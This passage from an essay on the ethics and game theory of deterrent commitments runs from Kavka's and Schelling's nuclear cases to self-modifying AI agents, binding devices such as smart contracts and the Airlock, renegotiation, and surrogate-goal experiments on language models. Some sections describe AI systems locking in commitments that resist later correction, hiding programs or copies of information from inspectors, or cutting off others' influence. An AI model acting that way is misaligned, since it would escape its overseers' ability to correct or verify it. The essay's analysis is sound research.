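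He accepted that either policy would probably deter the cautious governments of his day. But he wanted deterrence to work against reckless leaders too, and feared that a country might be slow to recognise one, as the Western democracies had been with Hitler. A gentler threat could then be worse even for the people it was meant to spare. For example, if a harsh threat leaves a 1% chance of a war that kills 50 million of the enemy's civilians, the expected deaths are 500,000. If a gentler one leaves a 6% chance of a war that kills 10 million, they are 600,000.

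Kavka also thought an enemy that knew about Scrupulous Retaliation could move its most valuable assets into cities, leaving few permissible targets. If the leaders adopted the policy in secret, missile crews and ordinary citizens would keep supporting what they believed was a threat of unrestricted retaliation.

Since Kavka wrote, weapons have become more accurate and some warheads much smaller, which makes limited retaliation more feasible. Dill and Sagan ask whether this strengthens deterrence by making limited threats more believable, makes nuclear war more likely by making the weapons easier to use, or does both. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), Joseph Nye sees the same tension and thinks the basic moral dilemmas haven't changed. Scott Sagan has proposed a stricter rule, which the Carnegie Council's *Nuclear deterrence* summarises: never use a nuclear weapon on a target that conventional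 weapons could neutralise.

Kavka had a different objection to No Intention, in which leaders put off deciding whether to retaliate. If they would in fact order a massacre, he could not see how the delay made their values any better. He also argued that a country can intend to retaliate even if its leaders do not. In his view, it is enough that the country can retaliate, has plans to do so, and probably would if attacked. Retaliation may be likely even while the leaders are undecided, because of their values or the command system.

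Kavka imagined a society in which every member secretly opposes retaliation and intends to take no part in it, but wrongly believes that everyone else supports it. After an attack, enough of them might still do their part for the country to carry out the commitment they had all rejected. They might feel that their comrades expect it, or think that someone else would fire the missile anyway.

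## Removing the choice by devices and self-modification

Kavka's imagined society might retaliate even though none of its members wants to. A defender could try to arrange something like this on purpose, by making itself unable to call off the retaliation if it changes its mind. On this view, which owes most to Schelling, a commitment lasts only if the defender cannot undo it in time, whether or not retaliating would be rational.

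A commitment that the agent has no power to drop stays in force whatever the agent concludes on reflection, and it can still deter. How well it deters depends on who could reverse it after an attack, whether they would want to, and how long it would take them. It need not be permanent. If retaliation follows within ten minutes of an attack, a commitment that takes an hour to cancel will hold. Schelling described a negotiator who sends an offer with a messenger who will be too far away to receive new instructions before the deadline. The negotiator may come to regret the offer but can't change it.

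### Putting a price on doing nothing

Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that making a commitment usually means visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. Suppose the defender in the two-move game arranges to lose another 15 if it fails to retaliate. Doing nothing after an attack is then worth −65 and retaliating is worth −60, so an attacker that knows this will not attack. Any penalty above 10 would work. Removing the option of doing nothing is equivalent to a penalty too large for the defender ever to accept.

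A penalty for failing to retaliate works only while the arrangement for collecting it lasts, and after an attack both sides would want it cancelled. The penalty can also turn out to be too small. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what a government could later gain by breaking its word, and that the government's aims may also change. In the two-move game, a penalty of 15 is enough if retaliating would otherwise leave the defender 10 worse off than not retaliating, but not if that difference has risen to 20 by the time of an attack.

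Patell and Guest contrast penalties with "foreclosure guarantees", which make it difficult or impossible to break a commitment. These guarantees work better for promises of restraint than for threats, because a country that destroys a weapon can no longer use it, while a defender that has threatened to retaliate can nearly always choose to do nothing. To remove that option, the defender needs something else that will retaliate without its involvement.

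### Leaving retaliation to a machine or another person

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme example in a 1960 text reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would bury a device capable of destroying all human life and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Apart from the risk of coding errors, the device seemed the ideal deterrent, because a Soviet leader who ordered an attack would be ordering the death of the whole Soviet population.

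The doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* also goes off if anyone tampers with it. Skyrms (2008), in *Commitment*, explains that this feature guards against its builders' second thoughts by preventing anyone from stopping the machine. After an attack, everyone, including the builders, would want to stop it, and an enemy who expected them to succeed would be more willing to attack. The enemy also has to know about the machine, which is why Dr. Strangelove is exasperated that the Soviet Union has kept it secret.

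Kahn described the machine in order to reject it. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and nobody would have a chance to intervene. The harm from a failure can outweigh the benefit of even very reliable deterrence. Suppose setting off the machine would leave the defender with −10,000 instead of −60. A 2% chance of attack then gives an expected payoff of −200, much worse than the −50 the defender would get with no deterrent at all. The machine would be worth having only if the chance of attack were below 0.5%, and false alarms would lower that threshold further. Kahn also expected the Soviet Union to build its own machine. He imagined versions that would enforce a published list of forbidden acts, and thought each country's list would probably begin by forbidding the other country to build such a machine.

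The Hudson Institute lists "inexorable" and "controllable" among Kahn's requirements for a deterrent. These are hard to combine, because any control that lets the owner stop a response to a false alarm may also let it stop retaliation for a real attack. The owner could keep control until an attack and lose it afterwards, but the machine would then have to detect a real attack by itself. In most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system, the nearest real counterpart to such a machine, officers still take the final step in launching retaliation.

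A defender can also hand the decision to somebody who would want to retaliate. Schelling mentioned extortionists who employ sadists to collect their money, and governments that openly give authority to a commander whose motives everyone knows. People had made a similar argument for giving nuclear weapons to European governments, which might in some situations be less hesitant than the United States. A delegate may also be harder to dissuade. For example, a business that uses a professional debt collector doesn't have to hear its debtors' pleas.

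The delegate has no wish to reverse the commitment, but the defender who appointed them might. If the defender can still dismiss its commander after an attack, it has every reason to do so. Otherwise, it has given power over its future to someone who may be too eager to use it. Delegation also doesn't really solve the hard case of an agent who sees no value in retaliating, because the delegate does see some value in it.

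### Rewriting the rule for making choices

An agent that can rewrite the way it makes choices may not need a machine or a delegate. Whether the change lasts depends on whether the new agent would want to use the same ability to undo it. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, calls the relevant property *reflective stability*. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, given the chance to modify its own code or build a successor, it would create only agents that think the same way in that respect. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips is stable in that goal, since an agent with a different goal would probably make fewer paperclips.

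An agent that approves of successors like itself may still replace itself with a different kind of agent. For example, an agent that wants its expected payoff to reach a certain threshold would accept a successor with the same aim, but it might also accept one that tries to get the highest payoff possible, since this would reach the threshold too. Such an agent is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

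Causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would cause, is unstable when others can predict the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is about to be copied and will then play one round of a game against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. If the agent follows causal decision theory, it will defect, and so will its copy. Causal decision theory therefore favours rewriting itself to cooperate before the copying, because the copy will then cooperate too and each will get 2 instead of 1. Once the copy exists, the theory no longer favours rewriting, because that would change only one of the two players.

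A defender whose code the attacker can read is in much the same position. Before the attacker looks, the defender can rewrite itself to retaliate. This would raise its expected payoff from −50 to −1.2, so causal decision theory recommends the rewrite.

Soares and Fallenstein also worked out that the rewritten agent would do whatever it would have been best to bind itself to do, judged by what it could still affect when it rewrote itself. This new agent is commonly called "son of CDT", the name used in the entry *reflective degree of freedom*. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) identifies two changes an agent must make to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act. It must choose a rule for responding to what it observes instead of a single act, and it must stop conditioning on its observations when it evaluates the rule. A defender that has made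 both changes therefore still counts, even after an attack, the 98% of cases in which the rule would have prevented one.

Son-of-CDT would retaliate after a failed threat and, unlike the builders of the doomsday machine, would not want to stop itself. It can delete the commitment, but it judges deletion from the same earlier standpoint, where a policy of deleting the commitment after an attack looks bad. Its values haven't changed to include a desire for revenge, and it still ranks −50 above −60.

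The commitment survives reflection if the agent judges it by its new rule, but not if it uses its old one. MacIntosh asked why Gauthier's defender should keep using a standard that was no longer useful. Son-of-CDT keeps using such a standard because it has no other left. That explains why it retaliates, but doesn't show that it should.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that this instability is a serious fault in causal decision theory because the correct theory would endorse its own use. It also reports that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time. Their position resembles Parfit's view of rational irrationality.

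### Commitments that come too late

The new agent honours only commitments that could have caused some benefit when it rewrote itself. Soares and Fallenstein use a case they call retro blackmail to show which commitments this excludes. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can still rewrite itself to refuse.

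If the agent would rewrite itself to refuse to pay, the researcher could work this out from its original code and would leave it alone. But causal decision theory treats the researcher's prediction as independent of what the agent does now. If the agent expects the researcher to predict that it will pay, becoming an agent that refuses would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. It might even spend up to $49 million to avoid becoming such an agent. Son-of-CDT has the same weakness against any prediction based on the agent as it was before the rewriting.

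The same reasoning applies to deterrence. Suppose an attacker decides whether to attack by studying a copy of the defender's code from last year. A defender that reasons causally won't adopt the commitment today, because doing so can't change the chance of an attack and would make it lose an extra 10 if the attack came. The table shows what a defender that rewrites itself today would do in different cases.

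| What the attacker's decision depends on | Can rewriting today prevent the attack, by causal reasoning? | Would the new agent retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's new code | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of its old code | No | No |
| Nothing further, because the attack is already under way | No | No |
| Its own plans, because it can't observe the defender | No | No |

An updateless agent that also accounts for the logical link between itself and the copy would adopt the commitment even when the attacker has only the old code, because it reasons that the attacker will have predicted whatever it decides now. Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to make this idea precise.

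A commitment is also useless if the opponent doesn't find out about it in time. Schelling considered two people who bargain by letter, where each offer becomes binding once signed. Both may sign before either letter arrives and be stuck with incompatible demands. Someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because the other side's commitment can't influence them. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), suggests that an AI system might deliberately close its channel for information about another's commitments to show that it can't be influenced, though both may try this at once. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that the advantage of committing first could push agents to commit before they have thought carefully, leading to disastrous conflicts.

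### Ways out of a self-made commitment

An agent that can rewrite itself once can often do it again. This doesn't matter if the rewriting has replaced everything that could change the rule. But if the defender still reviews its rules by their future effects, it will favour deleting the commitment after an attack. A defender that has locked its behaviour without changing how it judges outcomes will also look for ways around the lock. It might leave its own code alone and hand control to a successor that has no commitment to retaliate.

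The commitment therefore has to cover successors, copies and anything else the defender might build. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that even if an opponent can examine all of an agent's code, the agent may have changed something in its surroundings before it became transparent. For example, a defender could have hidden a separate program that will disable its weapons after an attack. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, raise similar problems for programs that read each other's code, since an agent may change its code after the inspection or keep hidden copies of information it has promised to forget.

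Checking for all this could be very difficult. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers an arbitrator, a far more capable system that would verify other systems' commitments. But researchers still can't explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does, so the arbitrator might need to be enormously more capable than the systems it checks, and running it could take more resources than the commitments were worth. An attacker would have little reason to contribute, since a believable threat would deprive it of the 10 it would have gained by attacking.

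An imperfect commitment can still deter. With the payoffs in the two-move game, the attacker will stay away unless it thinks the chance that the defender has kept a way out is more than 80%.

### What formal work shows about trusting a successor

Early formal work on self-modification concerned agents that act only if they can prove that an act is good. To build a successor that works the same way, such an agent would need to prove that the successor's proofs can be trusted. But by Löb's theorem, if a formal system that can reason about its own proofs can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their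 own reasoning are inconsistent.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder than approving a single act because the agent has to endorse in advance every judgement its successor might make. One way to avoid this is to restrict which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The paper also describes earlier constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, while their ability to prove things stays at or above a set level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found the same obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and proposed two logics that avoid it. These results concern what a defender could prove about its successor. The successor might well honour the commitment even if the defender couldn't prove that it would.

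The obstacle doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched proofs that some updateless agents of this kind would not prefer to modify themselves. An updateless agent shouldn't need a separate commitment, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes what they call fairness, which means that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to, including behaviour after any self-modification. In the two-move game, the policy "if attacked, delete the commitment and do nothing" leads to the same behaviour as "if attacked, do nothing". Both are worth −50, so the agent prefers the policy of retaliating if attacked, which is worth −1.2. More generally, any policy that includes self-modification is no better than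 one that produces the same behaviour without it.

The fairness assumption rules out an attacker that can be fooled. If the attacker saw the commitment in the defender's code but missed the instruction to delete it, the defender would prefer the policy of deleting it, which would be worth −1.0. The theorem also assumes that the agent judges policies from a standpoint before the attack. It shows that such an agent is stable, but it doesn't show that an agent ought to judge policies this way.

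Demski and colleagues found this theorem unsatisfying because a real agent can't work out its entire policy in advance. They proved a similar result for an agent that chooses one response at a time without knowing its later choices, but this result needs stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one response and can't force further modifications. The agent must know what rule it uses, and its separate choices must fit together. It must also be able to estimate the value of a future best choice without underestimating it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

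The theorems also depend on the agent's initial beliefs, which may be poor if it has had little time to think. A defender that began by wrongly believing that threats nearly always work might keep a commitment it should never have made. Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent to use better information unless it has a good reason to ignore it, but have not worked out how to achieve this for agents with limited computing power.

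### Devices for binding AI systems

Engineers are also developing devices that could hold an AI system to a commitment even if it later prefers to break it. Hammond and colleagues warn that such commitments could make high-stakes mistakes impossible to correct. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) predicts that software such as smart contracts, which carry out agreed terms automatically, will be more useful in the short term than legal contracts or public announcements, because it is unclear how reliably AI agents respond to legal or social pressure. But a smart contract needs a reliable digital source for the facts it depends on. A contract that triggered retaliation would need one to confirm that an attack had taken place, as Kahn's sensors did.

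Special hardware can prevent even a computer's owner from altering a running program and let outsiders check which program is running. Schlegel and Sun propose using it to let AI agents commit to forgetting information. A defender might use the same method to forget the code that cancels its retaliation. The protection is imperfect, since researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use.

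Other proposals rely on successors. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) mentions AI systems that deploy subagents with instructions others can audit. DiGiovanni adds that a system might commit in stages, perhaps by first passing its decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory and settling the details later. His model assumes that all commitments are fully credible, so it can't show whether a successor would keep one after a threat had failed.

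*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a device that doesn't depend on the agent's aims. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action will keep to the contract, and the Airlock carries it out only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI has to book a family's trip for at most €2,000 and can send their passport only to the consulate. When the AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission but has no approved rating, the Airlock blocks the booking.

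Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's constraints hold even if the agent tries to break them, assuming that the proof checker and the Airlock work correctly and that the descriptions of the agent's tools are accurate. The agent can't argue or reason its way out of the constraints, because they don't depend on its agreement.

This guarantee suits restraint better than retaliation. The Airlock can stop an agent from doing something forbidden, but it can't make an unwilling agent find a proof and act. It can carry out some steps by itself, such as refunding a deposit when a deadline passes. A defender might therefore use a similar system to hold a deposit that the defender would lose unless it proved that it had retaliated. With a deposit above 10, the defender would lose less by retaliating after an attack than by holding back, unless it and the deposit's would-be recipient agreed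 to cancel the contract.

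## Whether both sides would renegotiate after the threat has failed

The recipient of such a deposit would probably agree to cancel the contract after an attack. If the defender would have to pay a third party 15 for failing to retaliate, it will retaliate, and the third party will receive nothing. But if they cancel the contract, the defender can do nothing and get −50 instead of the −60 it would get by retaliating. It could pay the third party 5 to cancel and finish on −55, so both would gain. An attacker that foresees this can ignore the contract.

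Retaliation would leave both sides worse off, but the attacker has more reason to prevent it because it would lose 50, while the defender would lose 10. So a commitment that the defender can't escape alone may still fail if everyone with the power to release the defender would rather do so. A threat or agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not all prefer to replace it when the time comes to carry it out.

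### Punishments that the injured player wants to carry out

Subgame perfection doesn't guarantee that players would carry out a threat if they could renegotiate together, because it requires only that neither would gain by backing out alone. Ray (2006), in lecture notes titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives an example in which two people play the same game twice. If both cooperate in a round, each gets 4, but a player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 5. The game also has two equilibria, a good one worth 3 to each player and a bad one worth 1. The players agree to cooperate in the first round, then to play the good equilibrium if nobody has cheated and the bad one if somebody has. A player who cheated would gain 1 in the first round and lose 2 in the second, so neither cheats.

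The plan is subgame perfect, because neither player could gain by deviating alone from the bad equilibrium. But if they can talk again before the second round, both will want to play the good equilibrium whatever happened in the first. Cheating in the first round then goes unpunished, so they can't keep up the cooperation that was worth 4 to each of them, and both end up worse off because they can forgive each other.

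Farrell and Maskin (1989), in an article also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned this into a test for games that go on indefinitely. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame perfect and there is no point at which both players would be better off switching to what it prescribes at another point. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently reached the same condition, which they called internal consistency. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if there is also no point at which both players would prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

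Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma shows what kind of punishment survives renegotiation. In each round, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1. A familiar way to sustain cooperation is to threaten that both players will defect forever after a single defection. This threat doesn't survive renegotiation, because after a defection both players would rather go back to cooperating and get 2 a round than keep getting 0.

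Suppose instead that the player who cheated has to cooperate for one round while the other defects. The injured player gets 3 in that round, more than the 2 they would get by forgiving the cheater, so they do not want to renegotiate. The cheater gets −1 but accepts this because refusing would restart the punishment. Refusing would gain the cheater 1 now (0 instead of −1) and lose them 3 in the next round (−1 instead of 2). The original defection also gained 1 and then lost 3, so both are unprofitable as long as the next round matters to the player more than a third as much as the present one.

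The threat to defect forever requires the same degree of patience, so in this game the players lose nothing by using a punishment that survives renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin found this unusual. In general, each possible cheater must face a punishment that leaves it worse off than cooperation would, even if it responds as well as it can, and that leaves the other player at least as well off as cooperation would. Two firms that compete on price have trouble finding such a punishment, because a firm that cuts its price to punish a rival also gives up its own profit. They can share the full monopoly profit only if each receives at least about 32% of it. In a variant of stone, scissors, paper, no such punishment exists, and repeating the game achieves nothing. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in the proof of the general result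 and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The prisoner's dilemma example doesn't depend on that proof, because it can be checked directly.

Retaliation in the two-move game lowers the defender's payoff by 10, so even if the two sides expected to meet again, both would prefer to skip it and return to peace. A penalty that benefited the defender, such as reparations, would be more likely to survive renegotiation. But the attacker would pay reparations only to regain peaceful relations in later encounters, and the hard case has no later encounters.

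One could object that the test makes forgiveness too easy. If players ignore the past whenever that suits them both, it is not obvious why it should influence them at all. Farrell and Maskin admit that this question is delicate. They let past behaviour decide between two ways of continuing only if neither is better for both players. They don't rule out its influence entirely, because then no threat could work. They also describe work by Geir Asheim in which a social norm survives renegotiation, so either player can insist on returning to it at any time. A cheater may then be wise to refuse forgiveness, because the injured player could pretend to forgive, take advantage of the cheater, and then appeal to the norm to avoid punishment.

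### Contracts that the parties can cancel

In a single encounter, the defender can't rely on later rounds, so it needs a commitment from outside the game, such as a contract with a third party. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why these contracts tend to fail in the same way as the deposit. A contract can change a game's outcome only by making a player do something, at some point, that would otherwise be against its interest. If the game reaches that point, the player and the third party can agree to something better and share the gain. So if nothing hinders renegotiation, the contract has no effect on the opponent. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts contracts with capital investment, which a firm can't undo simply by reaching an agreement with its partner.

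Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, looked at a firm that tries to keep a competitor out by signing a contract with its workers. The contract commits the firm to produce more after the competitor enters than would then be sensible. If the firm and its workers have the same information, they will agree to cut production once the competitor has entered, so the contract deters nobody. But if one side knows something that the other doesn't, the high production can continue, because the less-informed side can't tell whether a cut proposed by the other would benefit both of them or only the side proposing it.

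Gerratana and Koçkesen found that a contract can also survive because the third party doesn't know what the opponent has done. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either a small share of some money, worth 1, or a large share, worth 3. A responder who rejects the offer gets nothing. Without a contract, the responder would accept either offer, so the proposer makes the small one.

Now suppose the responder first signs a contract to pay a third party a fee of 1 if it accepts any offer and nothing if it rejects. After the fee, the small offer is worth nothing to the responder, so it is willing to reject that offer, while the large offer is still worth 2. A proposer who expects the responder to reject the small offer will make the large one, and the responder ends up with 2 instead of 1.

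If the proposer makes the small offer despite the threat, the responder and the third party could both gain by halving the fee. The responder would then accept, and each would get a half instead of nothing. But the third party can't see the offer. A responder who had received the large offer would accept it even at the full fee, but would have just as much reason to claim that the offer was small. In the equilibrium that Gerratana and Koçkesen describe, the third party assumes that the offer was large and refuses to lower the fee, so the threat to reject a small offer survives. The threat would fail if the third party could check the offer, even afterwards, because the new contract could then lower the fee only for small offers. Hiding the offer from the third party doesn't preserve every threat. In another game that they analyse, the third party is just as badly informed, yet the contract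 can't change the result.

In deterrence, the corresponding third party would have to be unable to tell whether an attack had happened. That is hard to imagine for a nuclear attack, though a defender might be the only one to notice a theft of secrets. If the third party can see the attack and knows how much retaliating would harm the defender, it has no reason to suspect a trick when the defender asks to cancel the commitment.

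Two other studies of contracts are less relevant to failed threats. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether someone who sends an agent to play a game can gain by giving the agent a contract that the opponent can't see. Katz argued that such a contract can't serve as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve all the ordinary problems between the agent and the person who sent it, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Otherwise, terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk with it can also commit it against the opponent. These terms may be harder to cancel than a bare promise to retaliate, since the parties still need them for their original purpose, but Katz considered renegotiation only briefly.

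Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, studied contracts that people announce in public but can later change in secret, when agents have private information. Whether an announcement still has any effect depends on whether a more aggressive action by one side makes the other want to be more aggressive too, and on whether each side's actions help or harm the other. The secret changes come before the two sides act simultaneously, so the results concern whether an opponent should believe an announced commitment more than whether the commitment would last once a threat had failed.

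Private information seems to protect a commitment in these cases by preventing a deal that would benefit both parties. A more capable defender might be better at proving what it knows, for example by letting its partner inspect its records or its code. That would make it easier for the two to cancel their contract, and so harder for the defender to use such a contract as a deterrent.

### Charging the attacker for calling off the retaliation

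The defender may do better to bargain with the attacker. Suppose for now that the defender will certainly retaliate if they fail to agree, leaving the defender with −60 and the attacker with −40. If the defender calls off the retaliation, they get −50 and +10 respectively. Calling it off therefore makes the defender better off by 10 and the attacker by 50, and they can divide the total gain of 60 however they like through a payment from one to the other.

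If the attacker captures a share *s* of the saving, it ends up with −40 + 60*s* and the defender with −60*s*. Staying away would have given the attacker 0, so it is still deterred if *s* is less than two thirds. The last column of the table covers an attacker that is unsure whether the defender is committed and expects to keep its full gain of 10 if the defender is not.

| Attacker's share of the saving | Attacker pays defender | Attacker ends with | Defender ends with | Chance of commitment needed to deter |
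|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | −40 | 0 | Above 20% |
| Half | 20 | −10 | −30 | Above 50% |
| Two thirds | 10 | 0 | −40 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Five sixths | 0 | +10 | −50 | Even certainty is not enough |

An equal split would leave the defender with −30 instead of −60, and the attacker would still regret attacking. If the chance of an attack stayed at 2%, the defender's expected loss from the commitment would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. But the prospect of a split could make an attack more likely. An attacker that expects one risks losing only 10 instead of 40, so it will attack unless it thinks the defender is more likely than not to be committed. If it expected no deal, a one-in-five chance that the defender was committed would be enough to deter it.

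The defender also needs to receive the payment before giving up the ability to retaliate, or have some way of enforcing it later, because the attacker has no reason to pay once it is safe. After a nuclear war, neither side may have anything worth offering. A defender that wanted revenge would gain less by calling off the retaliation, so it would probably demand more.

These calculations assume that the defender would retaliate if the talks failed, which is the point in dispute. If the defender would reconsider and do nothing, the two sides start from −50 and +10, and the attacker has nothing to gain by paying. The defender might try to commit itself in advance to retaliate unless it receives 20. But if the attacker still refuses, carrying out this threat leaves the defender another 10 worse off, so it must again decide whether to carry out a threat that has already failed. The prospect of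 a deal can make a lasting commitment less destructive, but it gives a defender no new reason to keep its commitment if no deal is made.

### Agreeing in advance on a less harmful outcome

The two sides could also arrange a deal before anyone knows whether the threat will fail. One such deal is a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the safe version, the players change the instructions they give their representatives in a way that guarantees everyone at least as good a result as they would have had otherwise. They don't have to predict what that result would have been. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over some territory. They could tell their representatives to hold a lottery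 instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether self-interested players would choose to renegotiate if they acted through computer programs that could read each other's code. Each program in their design contains a default program, which might make an aggressive demand. The programs first compute what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result is wasteful and both programs are set to replace it with the same improvement, they do so. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

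For example, suppose two AI assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite slot, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0, as they do whenever the assistants choose different slots. If both assistants are willing to renegotiate, they can see from each other's code that they would clash and settle on the third slot instead.

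A player might refuse to include such a procedure for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players have no reason to refuse if they are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that an opponent who doesn't reach a deal with their program treats it exactly as they would have treated the default program alone. Under similar assumptions, a more flexible procedure guarantees each player at least what they would get from their least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the scheduling example, each person is guaranteed at least 1.

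These results don't show that a defender could add such a procedure to its threat without weakening deterrence. In the model, each player chooses its program before seeing the other's. An attacker that learns of the defender's commitment first can plan around the defender's willingness to settle. Any settlement that gives the attacker more than −40 reduces its loss from attacking, and one that gives it more than 0 makes attacking worthwhile. The defender could avoid this by agreeing only to settlements in which it receives the whole saving, but the attacker would then gain nothing by accepting. The programs also run exactly as submitted, so the model doesn't cover whether a defender would still follow its default after reconsidering.

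### Threatening something that does no harm

Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement that comes closer to leaving deterrence intact. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent the additional goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, and make the agent care about this exactly as much as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely as before to get her way, but if the threat fails and she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

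In the two-move game, the attacker is the target of the threat, so it would adopt the surrogate goal. It might let an agent decide whether to attack, one that minds the defender burning a certain sum of money as much as it minds retaliation. If burning the money also lowers the defender's payoff by 10, the defender can threaten to do that instead, and the agent should be equally deterred. If the agent attacks anyway, the defender burns the money instead of killing anyone. For a nuclear deterrent, this would remove the main moral objection to carrying out the threat.

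The surrogate goal would not make the commitment last, however. Burning the money after an attack would be as useless to the defender as retaliating, so the defender would have the same reason to reconsider. Oesterheld and colleagues also stress that a surrogate goal works only if it is credible, so the defender must believe that the attacker's agent really has it. An attacker that loses nothing when the money burns has an obvious motive to fake the goal. Even a defender that believes in the goal has no selfish reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both threats work equally well and neither is worse for it. The attacker could have its agent give in slightly less often to the harmful threat, but this could backfire if the defender failed to notice the surrogate goal and made the harmful threat anyway.

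Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked best, closely followed by a three-step procedure. The model first decides whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal. If it does, the model rewrites that threat as the corresponding ordinary one. It then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh session that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

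The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. On choices about burning money that involved no threat, it changed the models' answers by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The experiments used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. With GPT-3.5, the procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

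Oesterheld and colleagues separated the steps partly because they worried that a model might be less inclined to give in if it knew the threat was harmless. So the procedure with the fewest side effects works by hiding from the model, when it decides, that carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. A capable agent that could see its whole situation would know this, and the experiments didn't test whether such an agent would still treat burned money as a real loss.

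## Making retaliation an end in itself

A defender that held retaliation as a terminal value, something it wanted for its own sake, would have no reason to cancel its contract or delete its commitment after an attack. Even if it could reconsider freely and did so carefully, it would still want to strike back.

A defender that wants revenge for its own sake still has a reason to retaliate after deterrence fails, so it is not the hard case. But a defender that starts with no desire for revenge might deliberately acquire one to serve its other goals, even though retaliating would damage those goals.

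### Deliberate self-corruption

Kavka noticed that a defender can entrust retaliation to its own future self, as well as to machines or vengeful delegates. A pledge won't make the defender vengeful, so it has to start a process, such as a re-education programme, that it hopes will change its values. Kavka compared this to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits.

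If retaliation would be wrong, the process has to make the defender a worse person, for example one who cares more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka's third moral paradox is that a rational and morally good agent can be right to corrupt itself in this way. This conflicts with a belief he thought many people hold very firmly, that it is wrong to make oneself less virtuous on purpose.

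The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice their moral integrity, because if the sacrifice is justified, making it preserves their integrity. Kavka replied that this would be true if people could lose their virtue only by acting wrongly, but that someone can also do the right thing while expecting it to make them a worse person later. His reply seems correct, since someone who justifiably decides to become cruel still becomes cruel.

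Kavka also distinguished the risk of killing someone by accident, as when driving a sick person to hospital too fast, from the risk of becoming a person who kills deliberately, as when a mild-mannered youth joins a violent gang. A defender that tries to corrupt itself takes the second kind of risk.

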